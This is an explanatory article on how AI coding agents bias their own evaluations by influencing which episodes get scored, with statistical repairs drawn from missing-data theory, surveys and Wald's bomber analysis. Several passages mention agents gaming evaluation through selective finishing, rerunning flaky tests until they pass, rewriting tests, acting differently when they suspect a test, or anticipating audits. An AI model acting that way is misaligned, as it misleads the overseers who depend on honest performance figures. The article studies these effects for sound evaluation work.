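# Selection effects when an AI agent influences which of its episodes are evaluated

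## What does it mean for an agent to influence which of its episodes are evaluated?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run code, search files, call other software or send messages, and it takes many such steps before reporting back to a person. Developers, customers and safety researchers evaluate agents by setting them tasks, scoring the results and reporting an average. That average often covers only some of the agent's runs, because scoring costs money and some runs crash, time out or stop early. Leaving runs out does little harm if the evaluator picks the scored runs at random. But if the agent's own behaviour helps determine which runs are scored, the average can be far from the agent's real performance, and scoring more runs in the same way does not correct the error.

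### A coding agent and 1,000 tickets

Suppose a software company sets a coding agent to work on 1,000 tickets, which are written requests to fix a bug or add a feature. An *episode* is one run of the agent on one ticket, from the start to whatever ends it. Many researchers call this a "rollout", though *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) uses that word for the record of one episode. Assume for simplicity that every episode leaves a patch, a proposed change to the code, even when the agent gives up halfway. The *score* of an episode is the verdict on it, which here is 1 if the patch does what the ticket asks and 0 if it does not.

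The company wants to know the *target rate*, the share of the 1,000 patches that work. Suppose it is 60%. The company doesn't know this, because its reviewers look only at the *scored set*, the 800 episodes that the agent marked as finished. The patch works in 560 of them, so the company reports a success rate of 70%. Only 40 of the 200 unreviewed episodes have working patches.

The ten points between 60% and 70% are a *bias*, a consistent error in one direction. Unlike chance error, a bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows. With 10,000 tickets and the same habits, the company would still report about 70%, but with more confidence. This bias is a *selection effect*, which arises when whether an episode is scored depends on something related to its outcome. In survivorship bias, the best-known kind, the evaluator sees only the episodes that passed some filter, such as finishing in time.

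This arithmetic is of little use until the company chooses which success rate it wants to estimate. A real agent may decline a ticket and leave no patch. The company can count that as a failure if it cares how many tickets the agent resolves, or exclude it if it cares how good the agent's attempts are. Similarly, 70% is a good estimate of how often a patch works when the agent marks the ticket as finished, but a bad estimate of the success rate across all 1,000 tickets.

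Readers of published results often cannot tell what a figure measures. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents and found that none reports the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score. In 31 of the audit's 51 entries, the software drops failures without a visible count.

### Three routes

An agent can influence which of its episodes are scored. When the coding agent hands a difficult ticket back to an engineer, reaches the time limit, or declines the job, the episode never reaches the reviewers. The 200 missing episodes above each ended in one of these ways.

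An agent can also influence when scoring ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*, the announcement of a coding agent, describes a model trained to run tests repeatedly until they pass. Programmers routinely do this, and it is fine as long as the code improves between runs. But some tests are flaky, meaning they pass or fail by chance on the same code. An agent that reruns a flaky test until it passes will eventually end on a pass regardless of the patch's quality, and a score based only on the last run will record a success. Statisticians call this optional stopping, which means deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results so far.

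Finally, an agent can influence which episodes are evaluated by choosing its tasks. If the 1,000 tickets are in a shared queue and the agent prefers to pick short ones with clear descriptions, its *task mix*, the proportions of different kinds of task among those it receives, will differ from the mix in the queue. Even if reviewers score every episode, their figure may not hold for the tickets the agent did not pick.

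Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual page for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a queue like this. Several sessions work from one task list, and a session that finishes a task claims the next unassigned one on its own, provided no unfinished task blocks it. The feature is experimental and off by default, and a session has less influence over which tasks it gets than if it chose freely. But a session that works quickly returns to the list more often, and the lead session, which writes the tasks, is also an instance of Claude.

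### Why no intent is needed

A fixed habit that correlates with the outcome is enough to create a selection effect, even if the agent isn't trying to cheat. An agent could also game its evaluation by influencing which episodes are evaluated.

If the coding agent hands back every ticket whose number ends in 7, the scored set loses a hundred episodes, but the success rate stays about the same because ticket numbers are unrelated to difficulty. If it instead hands back every ticket on which its patch has failed the tests three times, the reported rate rises because most of those tickets are ones it was failing. This can happen even though the second rule is just as mechanical and the agent may have no information about any evaluation. An agent's habits can also make it look worse than it is, as when it merges trivial fixes on its own and sends only the awkward ones to a reviewer.

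Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Common reasons for stopping were to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), clarify a vague request (13%), and ask for missing credentials or access (12%), all of which seem like good conduct. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and that features of the product may cause some of the pattern. Whatever the cause, test software that discards episodes ending in a question will discard hard tasks more often than easy ones.

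Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Agents' Last Doubt* where intent is an even less plausible explanation. They trained a controller, a small model that tells an agent what kind of step to take next, on simulated retail and airline tasks from a benchmark called τ²-bench. To get training data, they copied an episode at a decision point, forced one particular action, let the copy run for a fixed number of turns, and graded it. The benchmark's grader evaluates only episodes that the agent or the user ended and gives all others zero, so every copy the researchers cut off scored zero, however well it was going. Handing over to a human ends an episode by itself, so it could score higher. The controller learned to hand over and did so at all 6,771 decisions in the test.

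Liu and colleagues argue that, with those labels, a controller would prefer the handover everywhere whether or not it could do anything else. They therefore reject the obvious reading that the controller had learned nothing useful about the tasks. They also declined to relabel the cut-off copies as if the agent had stopped, because that would have invented a fact about the agent's behaviour. Here the missing verdicts went into the data as zeros instead of dropping out, but the problem has the same cause: how an episode ended determined whether it received a real score.

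Two similar problems are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that a model that detects a test may behave differently during it, which makes the measurement unreliable even if every episode is scored. This concern motivates *EvalDetectBench* (2026). In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected an evaluation, compared with 39% of the others. The second problem is that an agent may tamper with the score of an episode that is evaluated, for instance by rewriting the tests so that a broken patch passes.

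### Three classes of missing data

An episode without a score is a piece of missing data, a problem statisticians have long studied in settings such as trials that patients drop out of and surveys with skipped questions. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the data to be missing. This work led to a scheme with three classes of missing data, and the class determines what an evaluator can still learn from an incomplete set of scored episodes.

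Let Y be the outcome of an episode (1 for success, 0 for failure), let X be everything the evaluator has on record about the episode apart from the outcome, such as a difficulty label on the ticket, and let D be 1 if the score is missing and 0 if it is present. The *scoring probability* is the probability that D = 0, meaning that a given episode enters the scored set. The definitions below follow *Is using multiple imputation better than complete case analysis*, a paper on clinical trials with yes-or-no outcomes.

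Scores are **missing completely at random** if Pr(D = 1 | Y, X) = Pr(D = 1), meaning that neither the outcome nor anything on record changes the chance that a score is missing. For example, a disk failure might wipe out 200 of the 1,000 episodes at random. About 480 of the remaining 800 patches would work, which is still 60%, so the company would lose only some precision.

Scores are **missing at random**, given what is on record, if Pr(D = 1 | Y, X) = Pr(D = 1 | X). The name is confusing, and Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random*, explain it through an imagined conversation between a clinician and a statistician. The clinician's health records lack many blood pressure readings, mostly those of young, healthy people, who tend to have low blood pressure. The missing readings therefore differ systematically from the recorded ones. But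 the records also include age and cardiovascular disease. If people of the same age and disease status have similar blood pressure whether or not a reading was recorded, the data are still missing at random and the analyst can correct for the gap.

The tickets work the same way. Suppose 600 are labeled "easy" and have an 80% success rate, and 400 are labeled "hard" and have a 30% success rate. That gives 480 plus 120 working patches, the same 600 as before. If 200 of the hard episodes, picked at random, run out of time, the scored set has 540 successes in 800 episodes, or 67.5%. But the success rate within each label is still right, and weighting the two rates by 600 and 400 brings the overall rate back to 60%.

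Scores are **missing not at random** if the chance of a missing score depends on the outcome even among episodes with identical records. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body mass index. A doctor who sees that a patient is overweight is more likely to weigh that patient, so heavier people have more measurements on file even among patients whose records otherwise match. Suppose the coding agent likewise hands back hard tickets when its patch is not working. This is how the company arrived at 70%. The reviewers saw all 600 easy episodes, with 480 successes, and 200 hard ones, with 80 successes. The success rate on hard tickets is therefore 40% in the scored set, but the true rate is 30%. Weighting by label now gives an overall rate of 64%, which is closer than 70% to the true 60% but still too high, and the error can't be detected from the scored set. Bhaskaran and Smeeth point out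 that no test on the available data can establish that values are missing at random, because the test would need the missing values.

When an agent influences which of its episodes are evaluated, the evaluator is usually in this last class. While it works, the agent comes across information that labels written beforehand don't contain, such as a test that keeps failing, a contradiction in the ticket, or a library that behaves strangely. That information affects whether the agent finishes, asks or gives up, and it also predicts whether the patch works. In a close parallel from medicine, *Methods for Addressing Missing Patient-Reported Outcome Data in Longitudinal Clinical Trials*, a study of dialysis patients, notes that health questionnaires often go missing because the patient is in hospital or too ill to answer. According to the study, "missing at random" is more plausible once the analysis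 includes the variables behind the gaps.

Better logging could partly do the same for agents. If the agent always hands over after three failed test runs and the log counts those runs, the log shows why the score is missing. But no episode with three failed runs ever receives a score, so the evaluator has nothing to compare the missing ones with.

### Why the question matters now

Older tests of language models mostly ask a question and grade the answer, so the model has little influence over what is evaluated. An agent has more influence because it decides when its run ends. Bolin (2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software sends the user's request to the model, which replies with either a tool call or a message. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The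 loop continues until the model writes a message, which returns control to the user. The model may use this message to report that the job is finished or to ask a question.

The jobs are also getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate, a figure Anthropic cited in February 2026. METR's November update was titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that frontier models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An agent has far more occasions to stop, ask a question, hand over the work or hit a limit during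 a week-long task than during a five-minute one.

There are too many runs for people to read. The share of GitHub projects with traces of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, Anthropic reported in an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. For its autonomy study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions by agents) from its public interface. Claude classified them because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data.

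## How large is the error when the agent affects which episodes are scored, and can it be repaired?

When reviewers read only some episodes, the size of the error depends mostly on how much more likely successes are than failures to reach them. Suppose the software company tries a second coding agent on another 1,000 tickets. Again 600 of the patches work, so the target rate is 60%. This agent hands back the tickets it thinks it failed, and marks 90% of the working patches and 50% of the broken ones as finished. The reviewers score all the finished patches, 540 working and 200 broken, and the company reports a success rate of 540/740, or 73%.

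The company would normally report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges contain the true value when the sample is random. Here the interval runs from about 70% to 76%, well above 60%.

### The error as a covariance

Let Y again be the outcome of an episode, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let R be 1 if the episode enters the scored set and 0 if it doesn't. (R is the opposite of D in the missing-data definitions.) Write E[ ] for an average over all 1,000 episodes. The target rate is E[Y] = 0.60, and the share of episodes with a score is E[R] = P(R = 1) = 0.74. The product RY equals 1 only for a success that has a score, so E[RY] = 0.54, and the reported figure is E[RY] / E[R]. Subtracting the target rate gives

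E[RY] / E[R] − E[Y] = (E[RY] − E[R] E[Y]) / E[R] = Cov(R, Y) / P(R = 1).

The numerator is the covariance of R and Y, which measures how much they vary together. It is zero if successes and failures are equally likely to be scored. In the example it is 0.54 − 0.74 × 0.60 = 0.096, and dividing by 0.74 gives about 0.13, the 13-point gap between 60% and 73%.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, applies this identity to opinion polls and stresses that it is only algebra. It holds for any scored set, whether chance, a rule or an agent's habits produced it. But it requires the scores to be correct, so it doesn't cover errors caused by an agent rewriting its own tests.

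For yes-or-no outcomes, the covariance is p(1 − p)(a − b), where p is the target rate, a is the probability that a success is scored and b is the probability that a failure is scored. In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5), again 0.096. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails, since any selection of episodes then gives the right answer. Because the covariance is divided by P(R = 1), the same gap between a and b produces a larger error when fewer episodes are scored. If the agent marked only 45% of its working patches and 5% of its broken ones as finished, the gap would still be 40 points, but the company would report a success rate of 93%.

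For quick checks, it is easier to use odds. The odds of success in the scored set equal the true odds multiplied by a/b. Here the true odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5, and working patches are 1.8 times as likely as broken ones to reach the reviewers. The odds in the scored set are therefore 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7, or 540 to 200. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so the company would still report 73% if the reviewers lost a random half of the finished patches.

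The error can also be negative. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model for which user feedback implied a quality of 34%, when the true figure was an estimated 83%. Users sometimes leave feedback because they loved an answer, but far more often because something went wrong. If "quality" means the share of good answers, the odds rule implies that a bad answer was between nine and ten times as likely as a good one to prompt feedback.

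### Why a larger sample does not help

The formula doesn't depend on the number of episodes, so with 10,000 tickets the error would still be 13 points. The confidence interval, now based on 7,400 scores, would shrink to roughly 72% to 74%. With 740 scores, the truth was about 8 standard errors from the reported figure, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a random sample. With 7,400, it would be about 25. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election, derives the general result that if the scored share stays constant, the distance in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

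Meng also rewrites the identity as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between R and Y, f is the scored share and σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. In the example ρ is 0.45, f is 0.74 and σ is 0.49, which gives 13 points again. This form is useful because it also gives the size of an equivalent random sample. Meng's effective sample size is approximately f / (1 − f) divided by ρ². For the company's 740 scores it is about 14, so the company would have learned as much from a random sample of about 14 tickets.

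From a large survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to the survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible US voters, about 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Such a small correlation causes so large an error because the population is so large. An agent's evaluator has a smaller population but probably faces much larger correlations, because whether a patch seems to be working is one of the main reasons an agent finishes or gives up, while whom people vote for has little to do with whether they answer a survey.

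The scored set alone is not enough to estimate ρ. As Meng points out, R equals 1 for every case in the sample, so it has no variation to correlate with the outcome. An estimate of ρ would give the error, and therefore the target rate. Any repair thus needs something from outside the scored set, either an assumption or more data.

*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of such methods for surveys, says that the analyst controls only one of Meng's three terms, data quality (ρ). That is too pessimistic for agents. A pollster can't force people to answer, but the company still has the 260 patches that no reviewer looked at and can have them reviewed.

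### What the scores establish without assumptions

Before any repair, the company can calculate the range of target rates consistent with its data. The rate is 54% (540/1,000) if all 260 unscored patches are broken and 80% (800/1,000) if they all work. These worst-case bounds, often called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, require no assumption about the agent. Their width always equals the unscored share, here 26 percentage points. More tickets would not narrow them, because the unscored share would stay the same.

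Each value between the bounds corresponds to a belief about the agent. The company can take the odds rule, put in different values of a/b and see what the same 740 scores would imply:

| Scoring probability of a success divided by that of a failure | Implied target rate |
|---|---|
| 0.675 (every unscored patch works) | 80% |
| 1 (no selection effect) | 73% |
| 1.25 | 68% |
| 1.5 | 64% |
| 1.8 (the truth in this example) | 60% |
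| 2 | 57% |
| 2.3 (every unscored patch is broken) | 54% |

The reported 73% is the row of this table for an agent whose decision to finish is unrelated to success. If the company makes only the weaker assumption that unscored patches work no more often than scored ones, the upper bound falls from 80% to 73%, and the reported figure becomes the highest value consistent with the data and this assumption.

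Xiao and Yu (November 2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent adopts a wrong answer more often when the search tool lists a document supporting that answer first. They ran ten models on the same 200 invented worlds under two orderings of the search results. Among worlds with a usable response under both orderings, Claude Fable 5 adopted the wrong answer 9.6 percentage points more often when the supporting document came first. But 40 responses were missing under one ordering and 34 under the other. Each missing response could move the result by half a point, so the bounds are 37 points apart, at −8.5 and +28.5. Xiao and Yu therefore treat even the direction of the effect as uncertain for this model, though they detect the effect in the other nine.

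Bounds matter more when the quantity of interest depends on rare cases. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives them for tail risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. The unscored cases could contain most of that loss, so the bounds can be wide even when few cases are unscored.

### Weighting by the scoring probability

If the company knew that the agent marks 90% of working patches and 50% of broken ones as finished, it could correct for the selection exactly. It would weight each scored success by 1/0.9 and each scored failure by 1/0.5, which gives 600 successes and 400 failures, a success rate of 60%. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, uses each scored episode to also represent similar episodes that have no score.

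A company that knew those two percentages would have little need for the method. In practice, an analyst estimates scoring probabilities from data recorded for every episode. Suppose the log shows whether the agent's last test run passed. It passed in 675 episodes, and the agent marked all of them as finished. It failed in the other 325, and the agent marked 65 of those as finished, one in five, regardless of whether the patch worked. The reviewers find 525 working patches in the group of 675 and 15 in the group of 65, the same 540 successes and 200 failures as before. The company can then count each of the 65 five times, which gives an estimate of 525 + 5 × 15 = 600 successes in 1,000 episodes, or 60%.

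Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, set out the two assumptions this correction needs. Scores must be missing at random given the recorded data, and every kind of episode must have some chance of being scored (positivity). Kim and Wang work with surveys and administrative data, and they need a separate random survey to learn about the people their large dataset leaves out. An agent's evaluator usually has a log of every episode, so it doesn't need that survey.

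Neither assumption is safe with an agent. Suppose that after a failed test run the agent marks a patch as finished when it has reason to think the test is wrong. The reviewers might then find 510 working patches among the 675 and 30 among the 65. The totals are still 540 working patches and 200 that don't work, and the true rate can still be 60%, but the weighted estimate is (510 + 5 × 30)/1,000, or 66%. The error can't be detected from the scores or the log. Positivity fails if the agent never marks a patch as finished after a failed run, or if it always hands over after three failed runs.

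### Wald and the missing bombers

The best-known example of survivorship bias is also an early case of this kind of weighting. In the popular story, the US military planned in 1943 to add armour to its bombers where returning planes had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told the officers to armour the engines instead, where they saw few holes because planes hit there had not come back.

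In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman checked the story against the surviving documents and found little support for its best parts. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and give no advice about armour. But a postscript cites a note by W. Allen Wallis, who worked with Wald in the same wartime research group. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald devised ways to estimate how vulnerable each part really was. So the mistake and the correction are probably historical, though there is no record of Wald overruling the officers.

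Wald's memoranda are more useful than the legend because they contain a method for correcting the error. CNA, a US naval research organisation, published them in 1980, although analysts had already used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. The reprint, *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), describes a hypothetical mission in which 400 planes set out and 359 return. Of the returning planes, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four.

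Let q be the probability that a plane survives a single hit, and assume for now that earlier hits don't weaken it. A plane with j hits returns with probability q^j. The number of planes that took j hits is therefore the number that returned with j hits divided by q^j, which is inverse-probability weighting. Wald doesn't know q, but he does know that 400 planes left. If enemy fire is the only cause of loss, the weighted numbers must add up to the 160 planes that didn't return untouched:

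68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160.

The solution is q = 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane 15% of the time.

To compare parts of the plane, Wald needs to know where bullets land on all planes, including the lost ones, so he assumes that they land in proportion to surface area. The engines make up 27% of the area but have only 19% of the 202 hits on the returning planes. Multiplying 0.85, the overall chance of surviving a hit, by 0.193/0.269 gives a 61% chance of surviving an engine hit, so 39% of engine hits are fatal. The fuselage has 35% of the area and 39% of the hits, and only 5% of hits there are fatal.

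Wald states that data from the returning planes cannot show both where planes are hit and how often a hit in each area is fatal. If every hit on the returning planes is in one area, either the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal, and the data fit both explanations equally well. He suggests working out the pattern of hits from the known spread of the guns, or firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they land.

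The company would face the same ambiguity if it studied only finished episodes to learn which errors keep its agent from finishing. If database errors hardly ever appear in those episodes, they may be rare overall, or they may end nearly every episode in which they occur. The company could tell which by logging errors in all 1,000 episodes. It can also apply Wald's other idea, since it knows that 1,000 episodes started. The weighted totals must satisfy 540/a + 200/b = 1,000. But this is one equation with two unknowns, and every row of the table above satisfies it. Wald could solve his equation because he assumed that all hits were equally likely to down a plane, which left a single unknown.

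### Combining two models

Weighting depends entirely on good estimates of the scoring probabilities. The company could instead predict the missing outcomes. In the version of the example where the agent marks one in five patches as finished after a failed test run, 78% of scored patches work when the last run passed (525 of 675) and 23% when it failed (15 of 65). Applying these rates to all 675 episodes whose last run passed and all 325 whose last run failed also gives an overall success rate of 60%.

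Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. Let m(X) be the predicted success rate for an episode with record X, and p(X) its estimated scoring probability. The estimate is the average over all episodes of

m(X) + (R / p(X)) × (Y − m(X)).

The second part, the correction, is zero for unscored episodes. For scored ones it is the prediction error, weighted up to represent the episodes without scores. If the prediction model is useless and gives 73% for every episode, but the scoring probabilities are right, the correction is −13 points and the estimate is still 60%. If instead the predictions are right but the scoring probabilities are wrongly set to 0.74 for every episode, the prediction errors cancel within each group and the estimate is again 60%. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate goes back to 73%. Kim and Wang prove in general that one correct model is enough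 in large samples. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with errors by AI judges, describes the technique as well established.

The doubly robust method protects only against a mistake in one of its two models, and both models use only recorded data. When the agent acts on information missing from the log, as in the version that gave 66%, the doubly robust estimate is also 66%.

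*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) applies this method to a system that selects its own evaluation data. An abstaining classifier is a model that labels inputs and may decline the ones it is unsure about. The goal is to estimate its counterfactual score, the average score it would have had if it could not decline. In one example, a company offers a free image classifier that declines hard inputs and a paid one that doesn't, and a customer wants to judge the paid version from the free one.

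Choe and colleagues prove that the missing-at-random condition holds automatically if the test data are independent of the training data. The classifier's decision to decline depends only on the input, which the evaluator also has, so the correct label can't influence it. Positivity is the harder condition, because a classifier that always declines a certain kind of input could be arbitrarily bad at it without anyone finding out. They suggest that in safety-critical uses a policy may have to require some chance of an answer on every input.

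The proof for classifiers does not carry over to agents. A classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, but an agent may fix a ticket on one attempt and fail on the next, and it can see how the current attempt is going before it decides to stop. The evaluator therefore needs to record more than the ticket. The evaluator could add the whole transcript of the episode, which contains much of what the agent saw. But no two transcripts are alike, so it is difficult to choose which scored episode should stand in for each unscored one.

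### Selection models

A selection model allows for unrecorded causes. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s for problems such as studying wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs.

The model has two equations. An episode receives a score if Zγ + u > 0, where Z is a list of recorded features, γ holds their weights and u stands for everything unrecorded. The outcome is Y = Xβ + ε, where ε again stands for what is unrecorded. The important step is to let u and ε be correlated, since the same unrecorded fact may lead the agent to finish and also make the patch work. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions, and u has standard deviation 1, then the average outcome among scored episodes is

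Xβ + ρσλ(Zγ).

In this formula ρ is the correlation between u and ε, σ is the standard deviation of ε, and λ is the height of the standard bell curve at Zγ divided by the area under the curve to the left of Zγ. λ is large for scored episodes that were unlikely to get a score. Heckman's procedure estimates γ from all the episodes, computes λ for each scored one and includes λ as an extra variable when estimating β. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts use a variant in which the second equation also has a threshold.

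Most of the information in this method comes from the bell curve. In the running example without a log, the company knows only that 74% of patches have a score and that 73% of those work. The yes-or-no variant has three unknowns: the scoring rate, the success rate and the correlation. With only two numbers to match, any correlation fits perfectly. A correlation of 1 gives a target rate of 54% and a correlation of −1 gives 80%, which are the worst-case bounds again.

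A variable that changes an episode's chance of being scored without affecting its outcome can solve this problem. The company could create one by randomly choosing some tickets and, once the patch for each is complete, telling the agent to mark even doubtful work as finished. The instruction comes too late to change the patch, so any difference in success rates between the two groups of scored patches reflects selection. But a company that can intervene at random like this also has a simpler and more reliable option.

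### Scoring some of the missing episodes

The simpler option is to draw 50 of the 260 unscored patches at random and review them. About 23% of the 260 work in this example (60 of them), so the reviewers might find 12 working patches among the 50, or 24%. The estimated target rate is then

0.54 + 0.26 × 0.24 = 0.602.

The 54% is known exactly, because the reviewers have already counted those successes. Chance affects only the estimate for the remaining 26% of episodes. With 50 reviews, that estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points, which adds only about 3 points of error to the overall rate after multiplying by 0.26. The company can therefore report 60%, plus or minus 3 points. This method doesn't require a model of the agent, a theory about why patches are missing, or useful features in the log.

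These 50 reviews make it possible to correct the estimate, which the first 740 alone could not do. They also take much less work than starting again, since a fresh random sample would need about 500 of the 1,000 episodes to reach the same precision. Even 20 follow-up reviews would give a margin of about 5 points, enough to show that 73% is wrong. Survey statisticians have known this method since at least 1946, when Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed visiting a random sample of the people who had not returned a postal questionnaire.

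When reviews are expensive or the concern is rare disasters, the company may prefer to choose follow-up cases deliberately rather than at random. *Hidden Tails* ranks unseen outcomes by how much ambiguity about tail risk observing each one would remove per unit of cost. For estimating an average success rate, a simple random sample is hard to improve on.

The draw must be random, though, and reviewers must judge every patch in it. If they can't judge 5 of the 50, those 5 could all have worked or all have failed, and the uncertainty grows by a tenth of 26 points, or 2.6 points. The selection effect may also come back if the agent can tell which unscored episodes reviewers will open later, so evaluators use random audits that the agent can't predict or affect.

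### When the decision prevents the outcome

Follow-up works only if there is an outcome to look up. The 260 patches exist, but an agent that declines a ticket outright leaves nothing to review. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, studies this harder situation, using bail as its main example. A court wants to know whether a risk-scoring tool predicts which defendants will fail to appear for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the data can show this only for defendants who were free before trial, because a detained defendant cannot miss the date. The judges' past decisions therefore determined which outcomes exist. A closely related problem in medicine is verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. It arises when doctors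 send only some patients for the definitive test, so nobody learns the true condition of the rest.

Standard corrections often fail on such data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a judge notices something in the courtroom that never enters the file, the analyst can only find a range of possible answers. Getting a single number requires the same two assumptions as weighting. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that the corrections often don't work even when the file is complete. For example, if all judges detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to learn from.

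Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. It starts with the most lenient judge, whose released defendants cover most of the caseload. The analyst has the tool rank these defendants by risk and removes the riskiest until the share released matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then counts how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear and compares this with the same figure for the stricter judge. If the judges received similar cases, the comparison is fair even when the judges saw information that is not on file.

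Contraction would only partly carry over to agents, because whether a patch works depends on which agent wrote it, whereas whether a defendant appears in court doesn't depend on which judge granted the release. The company therefore can't use a bolder agent's results on the tickets a cautious agent declined as a substitute for the cautious agent's own. It could instead run the same agent with several settings for how readily it declines, provided the settings don't also change how it works on the tickets it accepts.

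Recent papers deal with the missing outcomes in different ways. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies a case in which earlier treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether some patients would recover. It uses the usual accuracy measures for patients with known outcomes and asks experts to estimate what would have happened to the others, while acknowledging that these estimates are imperfect. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses new statistical methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for judging AI systems in criminal justice when the only data come from the human decision process that the AI system is supposed to improve.

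The company can rerun a random sample of declined tickets and instruct the agent to attempt them, whereas a court can't ethically release defendants at random to see what happens. The reruns estimate how well the agent does when made to try, which may differ slightly from how well it would have done had it chosen to.

The problem gets worse when a system learns only from the outcomes that its own decisions allow it to observe. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a lender that scores applicants, accepts those above a threshold and sees repayment only for them. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same loop in an AI system where a fast component decides which candidate actions to carry out. If that component wrongly gives an action a low value, the system never tries the action, so it never observes the result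 or corrects the value. Making the choice more random doesn't help if a cut-off still excludes low-valued actions. The paper's remedy is to give every candidate a minimum probability of execution, which guarantees positivity by design. The minimum can't be too small, because an episode with a 20% chance of being scored counts five times in the weighted average and one with a 1% chance counts a hundred times, so a few lucky successes could greatly change the estimate.

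## What goes wrong when the agent decides when scoring ends?

An evaluation can be wrong even if every result is recorded, because the agent may decide when to stop producing results. This optional stopping biases estimates, so that the measured success rate is too high or too low. It also causes false positives, in which a broken patch passes a test or a test confirms an improvement that isn't there. *SNOOP* (2006), which introduces a program for demonstrating these problems to researchers, notes that peeking at incomplete data raises the false-positive rate when there is no effect and exaggerates the effect when there is one.

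### Stopping at the first pass

Suppose the coding agent has written a patch that works only half the time, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The target rate, which the company wants to measure, is therefore 50%. The agent runs the test until it passes, then stops. The log contains every run, and the company calculates the episode's pass rate by dividing passes by runs.

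Half of such episodes pass on the first run and have a pass rate of 100%. A quarter pass on the second run (50%), an eighth on the third (33%), and so on. The average over many episodes is

½ × 1 + ¼ × ½ + ⅛ × ⅓ + … = 0.69.

The patch therefore appears to work 69% of the time, although nobody has hidden a failure.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the general formula. (A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.) If each run passes with probability μ, independently of the others, the average reported rate is

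μ log(1/μ) / (1 − μ),

where log is the natural logarithm. A true rate of 10% reads as 26%, 30% reads as 52%, and 90% reads as 95%. The error is largest, at about 22 points, when the true rate is a little over 30%.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that keeps writing patches for a ticket until a checker approves one. The checker is a program or second model that accepts or rejects the agent's work. If it approves half of the patches it sees, the approval rates for individual tickets will average 69%.

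### Which way the error goes

Milder rules than stopping at the first pass have the same problem. Shin and colleagues cite a 1968 proof by Starr and Woodroofe that the running average is always biased upward if someone stops when it first crosses an upper boundary, provided the boundary was fixed in advance and the average is certain to cross it eventually. The boundary may change with the number of observations. For example, if an agent reruns the test on the half-working patch until more than half of its runs have passed, the average pass rate per episode is π/4, or about 79%, an even larger bias than stopping at the first pass produces.

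Good and bad luck affect the score differently if the agent decides when scoring ends. The agent ends the episode after a lucky start, so the luck stays in the score, but after an unlucky start it collects more data, which dilutes the bad luck.

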